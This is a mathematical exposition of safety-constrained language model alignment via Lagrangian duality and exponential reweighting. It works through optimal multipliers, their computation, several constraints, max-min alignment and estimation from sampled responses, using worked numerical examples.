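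According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), Kullback already knew the formula for finite sets, and Donsker and Varadhan proved the general case. The finite version is enough for a language model with a maximum response length, since such a model has only finitely many possible responses. For unbounded scores on an infinite set, *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) requires $\mathbb{E}_P[e^f]$ to be finite, and also requires $\mathbb{E}_P[|f|e^f]$ to be finite to ensure that the tilted distribution reaches the maximum.

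The identity behind the single-reward optimum also covers policies that are not the best. With $r+\lambda h$ as the reward, it reads

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=D(\lambda)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

A policy's Lagrangian therefore falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026), a paper on decisions under uncertainty, uses the same identity to prove that the optimum is unique. In the three-response example, the reference model has a Lagrangian of 0.821 at $\lambda^*$, which is 0.098 below the maximum and matches its KL divergence from the tilted policy.

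### Why the minimum solves the constrained problem

So far, $D(\lambda)$ is only the value of a problem without a constraint. Its connection to the constrained problem starts with an inequality. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average reward minus its KL penalty. If $\pi$ meets the constraint and $\lambda\ge0$, then $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]$ is not negative, so

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]\;=\;L(\pi,\lambda)\;\le\;D(\lambda).$$

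By weak duality, every non-negative $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the objective of every policy that meets the constraint, and minimizing $D$ finds the lowest such bound. In the example, the bound at $\lambda=1$ is 0.920. The tilted policy at $\lambda=1$ meets the constraint and has an objective of 0.866, so the best possible objective lies between 0.866 and 0.920. A developer who stops the search early can compute a similar range if the tilted policy at the stopping point meets the constraint.

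The duality gap is the distance between the lowest ceiling and the best objective any policy achieves under the constraint. Strict feasibility closes it, and it does so by guaranteeing that $D$ has a lowest point. Suppose some policy $\bar\pi$ has positive average slack $\zeta$. Since $D(\lambda)$ is at least $L(\bar\pi,\lambda)$,

$$D(\lambda)\;\ge\;J(\bar\pi)+\lambda\zeta,$$

and the right side grows without limit as $\lambda$ rises. The dual function is continuous, so it must reach its minimum at some finite $\lambda^*$. In the example, a policy that always refuses has slack 1.3 and objective $-\ln 5=-1.609$. The dual function therefore lies above the line $-1.609+1.3\lambda$. It starts at 1.550, and the line passes that height at $\lambda=2.43$, so the minimum cannot lie any further out.

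The slope of $D$ at $\lambda$ is the average slack of $\pi_\lambda$. If $\lambda^*$ is positive, the slope there is zero, so the tilted policy meets the constraint with zero average slack. If $\lambda^*=0$, the slope cannot be negative, because a larger $\lambda$ would then give a lower value of $D$, so the tilted policy again meets the constraint. In both cases $\lambda^*\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\lambda^*}}[h]=0$, which makes $J(\pi_{\lambda^*})$ equal to $D(\lambda^*)$. Since $D(\lambda^*)$ is an upper bound on the objective of every policy that satisfies the constraint, no such policy does better than $\pi_{\lambda^*}$.

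The policy at $\lambda^*$ has an average reward of 1.011 and a KL divergence of 0.092 from the reference model, so its objective is $1.011 - 0.092 = 0.919$. The dual function gives the same value without using the policy.

Combining this result with the shortfall identity gives the exact cost of choosing any other policy:

$$J(\pi)=D(\lambda^*)-\lambda^*\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\lambda^*})\big].$$

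A policy that meets the constraint loses $\lambda^*$ for each unit of safety beyond the requirement, plus a penalty for differing from the tilted policy $\pi_{\lambda^*}$. Neither loss can be negative, and both are zero only for $\pi_{\lambda^*}$, so the constrained problem has a single solution. A policy that violates the constraint can have a higher objective, because the first loss then becomes a gain.

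The margin affects the dual function in a simple way. Since $h=g-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]-b$, one can take the constant part out of the exponential:

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[e^{(r+\lambda g)/\beta}\Big]\Big]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]+b\big).$$

The margin $b$ appears only in the final term, so raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 subtracts another $0.1\lambda$ from the curve. This moves the minimum from $\lambda = 0.96$ to about 1.03 and lowers the best objective from 0.919 to 0.819. With a margin of −0.73 or lower, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, because the policy trained for reward alone reduces average safety by only 0.726.

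At the other end, the largest possible gain is 1.8, which requires a policy that always refuses. With $b=1.8$ the problem is feasible but not strictly feasible. As $\lambda$ grows, the dual function falls toward −1.609, which equals the objective of always refusing, so there is no duality gap. However, no finite $\lambda$ reaches this value, so the method has no multiplier to return. With $b=2$ no policy meets the constraint, and $D$ decreases without bound as $\lambda$ grows. A multiplier that keeps growing during the search is therefore a sign that the margin is at or beyond the largest gain that reweighting the reference model can achieve.

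### What the derivation assumes

The problem in this argument is convex because the policy can be any distribution over responses. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same problem is not convex in the parameters of a neural network. Weak duality still holds in that case, but the duality gap may be positive, and the best multiplier may not identify the best policy.

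An extreme case shows both failures. Suppose a network can represent only two policies: the one trained for reward alone, and the one that always refuses. Only refusing meets the constraint, so the best objective is −1.609. The network's dual function is the larger of $1.550-1.226\lambda$ and $-1.609+1.3\lambda$. Its minimum is 0.016, at $\lambda=1.25$, so the duality gap is more than 1.6. At that multiplier the two policies tie, and training could return either one. With the closed-form multiplier of 0.959, training would return the policy that breaks the constraint. Real networks are far more flexible, but the example shows why a correct $\lambda^*$ does not by itself make the trained model safe enough.

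The formula also assumes that the scores are exact. The policy it finds has the required average slack as measured by the safety model, but people might judge the responses differently. If the cautious answer really deserves a safety score of 0 instead of 1, the reference model's true average is −0.1 and the tilted policy's is 0.27, so the true gain is 0.37 instead of the 0.5 given by the dual calculation.

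Finally, $\beta$ must be positive. Without the KL penalty, a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at a fixed $\lambda$ puts all its probability on the responses with the highest combined score. In the example, the dual function becomes the maximum of three linear functions, $2-1.7\lambda$, $1+0.3\lambda$ and $1.3\lambda$. Its minimum is 1.15 at $\lambda=0.5$. This is the optimal value of the constrained problem, achieved by giving the full answer 15% of the time and the cautious answer otherwise. But at $\lambda=0.5$ these two answers have equal combined scores, so every mixture of them maximizes the Lagrangian, including always giving the full answer, which violates the constraint. The optimal multiplier therefore does not determine which mixture to use. When $\beta$ is positive, the maximizer is unique because the KL divergence is strictly convex.

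### Replacing the KL divergence

The KL divergence belongs to a larger family, the $f$-divergences. Each one starts from a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and averages it over the reference model:

$$D_f(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[f\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the $f$-divergence with $f(t)=t\ln t$. Huang and colleagues show that the two-stage approach also works for other choices of $f$, but the dual function then requires an extra minimization.

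To derive it, write $u=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the factor by which the policy changes each response's probability, and $s=(r+\lambda h)/\beta$ for the scaled score. For each prompt, the task is to maximize $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[su-f(u)]$ over non-negative factors $u$ whose average under the reference model is 1. That last condition makes $\pi$ a probability distribution. It is an equality constraint, so it gets a multiplier of its own, $a(x)$, which can have either sign. Once $a$ is fixed, one can choose $u$ separately for each response. The best value for a response is the Fenchel dual of $f$,

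$$f^*(v)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{vt-f(t)\},$$

evaluated at $v=s-a$. The dual function is then

$$D_f(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{r+\lambda h}{\beta}-a\Big)+a\Big]\Big].$$

For the KL divergence, $f^*(v)=e^{v-1}$, and setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a=\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{s}]-1$. Substituting this gives $\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^s]$, the earlier formula. The logarithm in the KL version therefore comes from solving the inner minimization over $a$ explicitly.

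Other divergences usually need a numerical search for $a$ on each prompt. This is manageable because the expression is jointly convex in $\lambda$ and $a$, so one can minimize over $\lambda$ and all the $a$ values at once. The problem then has $\lambda$ and one variable for each prompt in the sample, rather than $\lambda$ alone.

The choice of divergence also changes the kind of policy that comes out. Take $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$, half the chi-squared divergence. The best factor is now

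$$u=\max\Big\{0,\;1+\frac{r+\lambda h}{\beta}-a\Big\},$$

which grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially and can be zero. With $\lambda=0$, the three-response example gives probabilities of 0.81, 0.19 and 0. The policy never refuses, whereas the KL version still refuses 4% of the time. Once the constraint applies, the two solutions almost coincide. The chi-squared version has $\lambda^*=0.936$ and probabilities of 0.29, 0.43 and 0.28, with an objective of 0.922. They are close here because the constrained policy stays near the reference model, where the two penalties are nearly equal.

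Huang and colleagues also let the reward depend on the multiplier in ways other than $r+\lambda h$. This extension covers MaxMin RLHF, which trains a model on behalf of several groups of people with different preferences and maximizes the average reward of the worst-off group. The opponent's variables are then weights on the groups, and one can again find them before training the model.

### Earlier methods that solve for the multipliers first

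Researchers in reinforcement learning had been combining exponential reweighting with a convex dual problem for more than a decade when Huang and colleagues introduced the closed form with the words "Perhaps surprisingly".

Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, wanted an agent to improve its behavior without moving too far from the data it had already collected. They maximize expected reward under a limit $\epsilon$ on the KL divergence between the new distribution of states and actions and the observed one, $q(s,a)$. Since the divergence has a limit instead of a fixed price, the price itself becomes an unknown multiplier, $\eta$. Their dual function is

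$$\eta\ln\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\exp\!\Big(\epsilon+\frac{\delta(s,a)}{\eta}\Big),$$

where $\delta(s,a)$ is the action's reward plus the expected change in the value of the agent's state. They minimize this function with a standard optimizer and then compute the new policy by reweighting $q$ by $e^{\delta/\eta}$. Here the logarithm is outside the whole sum, because the agent's actions affect which states it visits.

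Peters and colleagues also found a limit of reweighting when they used the method to choose strokes for a simulated table tennis robot. Starting from a policy that succeeded about 24% of the time, the method could settle too early at about 39%, while better starting policies led to success rates of up to 59%. Reweighting can only favor actions that the starting policy tries often enough, or, in a language model's case, responses that the reference model produces often enough.

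*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) studies the language model counterpart, which maximizes reward under a limit on KL divergence. The solution is again a tilted distribution, and the limit determines how strong the tilt is. The safety problem instead fixes the weight on KL divergence, $\beta$, and solves for the multiplier on the safety constraint.

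Two methods from 2018 separate calculating the best distribution from training a network. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* first reweights sampled actions, then fits the network to the result by supervised learning. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* uses the same split and finds the reweighting temperature from a convex dual function, because tuning it by hand is difficult.

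Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, brought the idea to language models. They specify averages that the model's output should have. In one of their examples, every text must be about sports and half of the texts must mention a female character. Among all distributions with those averages, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model $a(x)$. When finite multipliers suffice, the answer is

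$$p(x)\;\propto\;a(x)\,e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(x)},$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists the features and $\lambda$ has one multiplier for each. A requirement on every single text, like the one about sports, can push its multiplier toward infinity, as the ban on unsafe responses does.

Their procedure closely resembles the first stage of Huang and colleagues' method. They sample texts from the original model and give each one the weight $e^{\lambda\cdot\phi}$. They then adjust $\lambda$ until the squared error between the weighted averages of the features and their targets falls below 0.01. After that, they train a new model to match $p$. They argue that this separates the relatively easy problem of finding the target distribution from the harder one of producing a model that can sample from it.

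There is no reward in their problem, but one can absorb the reward into the starting distribution. Let $\pi_0$ be the best policy for reward alone. The identity for the Lagrangian at $\lambda=0$ becomes

$$J(\pi)=D(0)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)\big],$$

so maximizing $J$ under the safety constraint means finding the safe policy closest to $\pi_0$. This is Khalifa and colleagues' problem with $\pi_0$ as the original model, an inequality instead of an equality, and an average over prompts. In the three-response example, safety lowers the objective from 1.550 to 0.919. The difference, 0.631, is the KL divergence of the safe policy from the one trained for reward alone.

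The closest precedent for the safety constraint comes from robot control. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, maximize reward under limits on both expected cost and KL divergence. Their best policy reweights the current one by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\Big),$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the total future reward and cost that follow from an action. They find $\lambda$ and $\eta$ together by minimizing a convex function that also averages the logarithm of an exponential average, then fit a network to the reweighted policy. They prove that strict feasibility closes the duality gap and note that $\lambda$ goes to infinity when no allowed policy meets the cost limit. On simulated driving and navigation tasks, their method reached the same reward as the methods they compared it with after 100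 to 1,000 times fewer constraint violations.

These robot methods repeat both steps many times. The future reward and cost of an action depend on what the agent does next, so each change to the policy changes $Q_r$ and $Q_c$, and the methods must solve for the multipliers again. A reward or safety model scores a complete response, and the score doesn't depend on which policy produced the response. The function $D(\lambda)$ therefore stays fixed while the language model changes, so one minimization is enough.

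## Finding the best multiplier

The dual function depends on one number, so finding $\lambda^*$ means finding where the function's slope is zero. The slope and curvature are averages under the tilted policy, and together they determine when $\lambda^*$ exists, when it is unique and how to compute it.

### Slope and curvature

Differentiating $D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z_\lambda(x)]$ brings down a factor $h/\beta$ inside the exponential average:

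$$D'(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\tfrac{h}{\beta}\,e^{(r+\lambda h)/\beta}\big]}{Z_\lambda(x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[h].$$

The slope of the dual function is the average slack of the tilted policy. Raising $\lambda$ also changes the policy, but that change has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian because $\pi_\lambda$ already maximizes it.

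For the curvature, differentiate again. As $\lambda$ rises, the probability of each response changes in proportion to how far its slack is from the average for that prompt, and the result is a variance:

$$D''(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)}[g(x,y)]\Big].$$

Here $g$ can replace $h$ because they differ by a constant. Chittepu and colleagues derive the slope and curvature of the dual for their version with a limit on cost. The curvature depends only on differences in safety between responses to the same prompt. If all responses to any one prompt are equally safe, the curvature is zero and no reweighting can improve safety, even if some prompts get much safer responses than others.

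In the three-response example with $b=0.5$, the curvature is 0.85 at $\lambda=0$, peaks at about 1.46 near $\lambda=0.7$, and is 1.34 at $\lambda^*=0.959$.

A variance is never negative, so $D$ is convex and the average safety of the tilted policy never falls as $\lambda$ rises. The objective $J(\pi_\lambda)$ equals $D(\lambda)-\lambda D'(\lambda)$, so its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $-\lambda D''(\lambda)$. When $\lambda$ is positive, each gain in average safety therefore lowers the objective.

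Convexity also gives a test for whether $\lambda^*=0$. If the slope at zero is nonnegative, it is nonnegative for all $\lambda>0$, so zero is a minimizer. The slope at zero is the average slack of the policy trained for reward alone, and we can compute it without training that policy.

The minimizer is unique if $D$ is strictly convex, which holds when the variance is positive. The tilted policy gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference model, so the variance is positive at every $\lambda$ or at none. It is zero only if, for almost every prompt, all responses are equally safe. In that case the average slack is $-b$ for every policy. Strict feasibility requires $b<0$, so $D$ is an increasing line with its minimum at $\lambda=0$. With one constraint, strict feasibility is therefore enough for $\lambda^*$ to exist and be unique. Huang and colleagues also assume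 positive variance, which they need for their convergence rate.

### Near the limit of feasibility

At a positive $\lambda^*$ the slope is zero, so a small increase in the margin $b$ raises $\lambda^*$ by the increase divided by the curvature. This explains why $\lambda^*$ rose from 0.96 to 1.03 earlier when $b$ rose by 0.1, since the curvature was 1.34 and $0.1/1.34\approx0.07$. The effect grows as $b$ approaches 1.8, the gain from always refusing.

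| Margin $b$ | $\lambda^*$ | Probability of refusal | Curvature at $\lambda^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.34 |
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 2.39 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 1.7 | 3.61 | 0.90 | 0.092 |
| 1.79 | 6.00 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
| 1.799 | 8.31 | 0.999 | 0.0010 |

Close to the limit of 1.8, only the two safest responses matter. Their safety scores differ by 1, so the odds of the cautious answer against refusal fall in proportion to $e^{-\lambda}$. Each tenfold cut in the distance to the limit adds about $\ln 10\approx2.3$ to $\lambda^*$, so no finite multiplier works at the limit.

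The multiplier grows slowly, so a high refusal rate is an earlier sign of the problem than a large multiplier. At $b=1.7$ the multiplier is only 3.61, but the policy already refuses 90% of the time.

The argument that capped $\lambda^*$ at 2.43 in the example with $b=0.5$ works for any policy $\bar\pi$ with average slack $\zeta>0$. Since $J(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\zeta\le D(\lambda^*)\le D(0)$,

$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{D(0)-J(\bar\pi)}{\zeta}.$$

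The limit of 2.43 came from a policy that always refuses. A policy that always gives the cautious answer has a better objective, −0.204, but its slack is only 0.3, so its limit is weaker, at 5.85. Any value of $D$ found during the search can replace $D(0)$ and tighten the limit.

Papers on constrained reinforcement learning use the same argument. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) states that, under strict feasibility, every level set of the dual function (the multipliers at which it stays below a given value) is bounded. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) bounds the multipliers by one over the slack, which is what the formula above gives when no two policies' objectives differ by more than 1.

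To use the bound, we must know that $\bar\pi$ has positive slack. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) provides a certificate, which subtracts the required safety level and a policy-dependent term from a candidate policy's estimated safety. If the remainder is positive, it is a valid slack and gives a bound on the multiplier.

### Projected gradient descent

Huang and colleagues minimize $D$ by projected gradient descent, which repeats the update

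$$\lambda^{(t+1)}=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda^{(t)}-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\lambda^{(t)}}}[h]\big\}$$

with a fixed step size $\eta$. This is the multiplier update of the alternating methods, except that each step only reweights scored responses.

The projection onto non-negative values matters when the margin is loose. With $b=-1$ in the example, the policy trained for reward alone already complies, so $\lambda^*=0$. Without the projection, the search ends at $\lambda=-0.45$. This negative weight rewards unsafe responses, so the full answer's share rises from 78% to 91%, until the policy loses as much safety as the constraint permits. Huang and colleagues criticize Constrained DPO for omitting the projection.

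Their convergence theorem has two phases. Suppose the curvature is at least $\mu/\beta$ within a distance $\tau$ of $\lambda^*$, and let $G$ be the largest absolute safety score. From a distant start, the gap between $D(\lambda^{(t)})$ and the minimum shrinks at least in proportion to $1/t$. Once $\lambda$ is within $\tau$ of $\lambda^*$, the error shrinks geometrically. The number of steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of $\lambda^*$ is

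$$O\!\left(\frac{G}{\mu}\left(\max\Big\{\ln\frac{\tau}{\varepsilon},0\Big\}+\frac{(\lambda^{(0)}-\lambda^*)^2}{\tau^2}\right)\right).$$

The fast phase has to be local, because the curvature can approach zero for large $\lambda$, as in the table above.

The factor $G$ in this theorem should be $G^2$. Huang and colleagues state that the curvature of $D$ is at most $G/\beta$, and they take the step size $\eta=\beta/G$ from that bound. But the curvature is a variance divided by $\beta$, and the variance of a score between $-G$ and $G$ can be as large as $G^2$. The correct bound is

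$$D''(\lambda)\;\le\;\frac{G^2}{\beta}.$$

A check on units gives the same answer, since doubling every safety score quadruples the variance but only doubles $G/\beta$. The standard theorem therefore guarantees a step size of $\beta/G^2$. If $G\le1$, the printed bound still holds and the printed step is shorter than necessary. If $G>1$, the printed step can be too long.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses whose rewards are equal and whose safety scores are 10 and −10, with $\beta=1$ and $b=1$. The printed step size is $1/10$. At $\lambda=0$ the average slack is −1, so the first update gives $\lambda=0.1$. The slack there is 6.6, so the next update makes $\lambda$ negative and the projection resets it to 0. The search then alternates between 0 and 0.1 forever. With the corrected step size of $1/100$, it moves from 0 to 0.01 and then to 0.01003, which equals $\lambda^*$ to five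 decimal places.

The error probably did not affect the experiments, because Huang and colleagues used a constant step of 1 there instead of the theorem's step size. They show geometric convergence from $\lambda=1$ for several margins. Zhang and colleagues, who use the same safety model, report responses with scores below −20. With $\beta=0.1$ and $G=20$, the printed step would be 0.005 and the corrected one 0.00025.

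Such long steps can work because the actual curvature is far below the worst case. One can estimate it from the safety gains that Huang and colleagues predict at different multipliers. The predicted gain rises from 0.09 to 1.20 as $\lambda$ goes from 0.35 to 0.50, so the average curvature over that range is about 7.4. Between 1.25 and 2.0 it is about 1.1. The worst-case bound would be 4,000. Gradient descent converges near the minimum if the step is below 2 divided by the curvature there, so by this estimate a step of 1 works for the largest margins but overshoots for margins near 1, unless their code scales the gradient differently. Zhang and colleagues leave the curvature bound as an unspecified constant, so the slip does not affect their results.

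### Bisection

With a single constraint, there is no need to choose a step size. The slope never decreases, so its sign at any $\lambda$ tells which side of that point the minimizer is on. Bisection uses only this sign:

1. Compute the average slack at $\lambda=0$. If it is zero or positive, return $\lambda^*=0$.
2. Find an upper end where the slack is positive, either from the bound above or by doubling $\lambda$ until the sign changes.
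3. Compute the slack at the midpoint, keep the half of the interval in which the sign changes, and repeat.

In the three-response example, the interval starts at 0 to 2.43. The slack is 0.31 at 1.215, so $\lambda^*$ is below 1.215. The slack is −0.50 at 0.608 and −0.06 at 0.911, so $\lambda^*$ is between 0.911 and 1.215. Twelve halvings in total narrow the interval to less than 0.001. Gradient descent from zero with the guaranteed step of 0.25 needs 17 updates to bring the error below 0.001.

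The difference is much larger near the limit of feasibility. At $b=1.79$ the curvature around $\lambda^*$ is 0.0099, so each gradient step removes about 0.25% of the remaining error, and reducing that error a thousandfold takes about 2,800 steps. Bisection needs 19 halvings, even starting from the refusing policy's very loose upper limit of 316. If no policy meets the margin, doubling never finds a positive slack, and a cap on $\lambda$ lets the search stop with a clear error message.

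Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to choose each step, is faster close to the solution. From $\lambda=1$ it reaches 0.958 in one step. But where the curvature is tiny it can jump far past the minimum, so it needs bisection as a safeguard.

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar search to limit how far a model's distribution over the next token can move in one reinforcement learning update. The corrected distribution is a blend of the old and new ones, and a single multiplier sets the proportions. *TROLL* finds this multiplier by minimizing a convex function of one variable with a few rounds of ternary or $n$-ary bracketing, which tests several points at once and keeps the part of the interval that contains the minimum. It repeats the search for each token whose distribution moves too far, whereas safety alignment requires one search for the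 whole model.

### Several constraints

A developer may want to limit several things at once, such as harmful advice and privacy violations. Each requirement $j$ has its own safety score $g_j$, margin $b_j$, slack $h_j$ and multiplier $\lambda_j\ge0$, and the tilted policy uses $r+\sum_j\lambda_jh_j$. Li and colleagues also allow several goals that have no required level. The developer fixes these goals' weights in advance, so their weighted sum replaces $r$.

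With several constraints, the slope becomes a vector of average slacks, one for each constraint, and the curvature becomes a matrix equal to the average within-prompt covariance of the safety scores divided by $\beta$. Covariance matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so $D$ is still convex. If the vector of safety scores has length at most $G$, the largest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix is at most $G^2/\beta$, and projected gradient descent works as before, with each negative multiplier reset to zero.

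At the minimum, every constraint holds, and every constraint with a positive multiplier holds with equality. However, one can no longer test the constraints separately, because enforcing one can make the policy violate another. In the three-response example, a second constraint could require the policy to refuse no more often than the reference model, which refuses 20% of the time. The policy trained for reward alone meets this limit, refusing only 4% of the time, but the best policy under the safety constraint alone refuses 28% of the time and violates it. With both constraints, the best policy gives the full answer 25% of the time, the cautious answer 55% and a refusal 20%. The multiplier on safety rises from 0.96 to 1.15, the multiplier on the refusal limit is 0.76, and the objective falls from 0.919 to 0.890.

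The bound from a strictly feasible policy also carries over. Wachi and colleagues let each constraint have its own slack, $\zeta_j$ in the present notation, and the earlier argument then gives

$$\sum_j\lambda_j^*\zeta_j\;\le\;D(0)-J(\bar\pi).$$

A single policy must satisfy all the constraints with room to spare. It is not enough to have a different policy for each one.

With several constraints, the best multipliers may not be unique. If a developer enters the same constraint twice, for example, only the sum of the two multipliers affects the policy, so any split of 0.959 between them is optimal. Huang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the safety scores to be linearly independent, meaning that no combination $\sum_jv_jg_j(x,y)$ with weights that are not all zero depends on the prompt alone. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the covariance matrix is positive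 definite, which makes the optimal multipliers unique.

The condition is sufficient for unique multipliers but not necessary. For example, if the duplicated constraints have margins of 0.5 and 0.3, only the stricter one can have a nonzero multiplier, so the multipliers are unique again. The KL penalty makes the best policy unique in every case, so duplicates make the multipliers harder to interpret but don't change the model.

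Zhang and colleagues make the stronger assumption that, for every prompt, the vectors of safety scores span all $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is the number of constraints, and some response scores zero on all of them. This assumption fails on any prompt whose possible answers are all equally safe, such as an arithmetic question, although they call it mild. Huang and colleagues' condition allows such prompts as long as the scores vary independently on other prompts.

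With two or more constraints, simple bisection does not work because the sign of one slope no longer locates the solution. The problem is still small, with one variable per constraint, and standard convex solvers can use the slopes and the curvature matrix.

### Max-min alignment does not always select one reward

The two-stage approach also covers max-min alignment, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced. With a reward $r_u$ for each group $u$, the problem is

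$$\max_\pi\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Their algorithm finds the group that is currently worst off, takes a PPO step on that group's reward, and repeats.

Group weights can replace multipliers because, for a fixed policy, the lowest group reward equals the minimum weighted average of the group rewards over non-negative weights that sum to one. *MPO* (2025) also notes that minimizing the weighted-reward problem over the weights gives the max-min problem.

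In an appendix, Huang and colleagues incorrectly state that the best weights always put all the weight on one group, so that it is enough to compute the dual function for each reward separately and choose the smallest value.

Take one prompt with two responses, A and B, each with reference probability 0.5, and set $\beta=1$. Group 1 gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, while group 2 has the opposite preferences. With weight $w$ on group 1, the dual function is

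$$D(w)=\ln\!\big(\tfrac12e^{w}+\tfrac12e^{1-w}\big).$$

Its value is $\ln\frac{e+1}{2}\approx0.62$ at $w=0$ and $w=1$, but only 0.5 at $w=\frac12$. The best policy is the reference model, which gives each group an average reward of 0.5. Training for group 1 alone raises the probability of A to 0.73 and leaves group 2 with an average reward of 0.27. After the KL penalty, the max-min objective falls from 0.5 to 0.16, so the shortcut is worse than not training.

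The mistake is to fix the policy before choosing the weights. For a fixed policy, the weighted average is linear in the weights, so putting all the weight on the worst-off group minimizes it. But in the dual function, the policy changes with the weights. This makes the function convex, so its minimum can be in the interior.

We can use the slope of the dual function to check when a single reward is enough. Let $\pi_u$ be the best policy for group $u$ alone. Moving a little weight from $u$ to another group $v$ changes the dual function at the rate $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[r_v]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[r_u]$. All the weight belongs on $u$ only if this rate is non-negative for every $v$, which means that group $u$ is no better off than any other group even when the model is trained only on $u$'s reward.

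Whether that happens can depend on where the zero of each group's reward scale is set, which is arbitrary. If group 1's rewards are 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, its preferences are the same. But group 2 is then never better off than group 1, and the best weights put everything on group 2. Measuring each group's reward relative to its average under the reference model removes this dependence, just as the margin does for safety.

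Huang and colleagues left the max-min application to future work, so none of their experiments rely on the claim. The two-stage approach still works for max-min alignment if one minimizes over all the weights instead of comparing single rewards. With two groups, this is again a one-variable bisection.

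## Estimating the multiplier from sampled responses

The slope of the dual function is an average over all possible responses to every prompt, which nobody can compute for a real language model. Huang and colleagues estimate it from a set of responses that they sample and score once. With too few responses per prompt, this plug-in estimate systematically underestimates how far a given multiplier moves the policy.

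### The procedure

1. Draw $K$ prompts and sample $I$ responses to each from the reference model.
2. Score every response for reward, $r_{ki}$, and safety, $g_{ki}$, and compute the average $\bar g$ of all $KI$ safety scores.
3. For a trial value of $\lambda$, give each response a softmax weight within its own prompt:

$$w_{ki}(\lambda)=\frac{e^{(r_{ki}+\lambda g_{ki})/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{I}e^{(r_{kj}+\lambda g_{kj})/\beta}}.$$

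4. Average the safety scores with these weights, then subtract the reference average and the margin:

$$\widehat{D}'(\lambda)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{I}w_{ki}(\lambda)\,g_{ki}-\bar g-b.$$

The search then adjusts $\lambda$ until this estimated slope is zero. Without its final $-b$ term, the formula gives the predicted gain in average safety at that $\lambda$.

The weights don't include reference probabilities because likely responses already appear more often in the sample. This is self-normalized importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to represent another.

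In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, the sample for one prompt might contain two full answers, one cautious answer and one refusal. At $\lambda=1$, the weights are 0.13 for each full answer and 0.37 for each of the other two responses. The weighted average safety is 0.83, while the tilted policy's true average is 0.755.

The first two steps take almost all the computation, and their results do not depend on $\lambda$, $b$ or $\beta$. The margin is subtracted only at the end, so one curve of predicted gain against $\lambda$ gives the multiplier for every margin. A new $\beta$ requires new weights but no new responses or scores. A new safety model requires rescoring the stored responses, and only a new reference model or new prompts require sampling again.

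Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, for a total of 128,000 responses, more than twice as many as Constrained DPO generates. Their method saves computation because it does not train the model while searching for the multiplier.

### Bias toward the reference model

With one response per prompt, that response has weight 1 for every $\lambda$. The weighted average therefore always equals $\bar g$, so the predicted gain is zero and the search finds no multiplier for any positive margin.

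More responses help, but a weighted average can never exceed its largest term. The predicted gain is therefore at most

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_i g_{ki}-\bar g,$$

the average of the best sampled safety scores minus the reference average. If the margin is above this ceiling, the search fails even when a suitable policy exists. If the margin is just below it, the search returns a very large multiplier.

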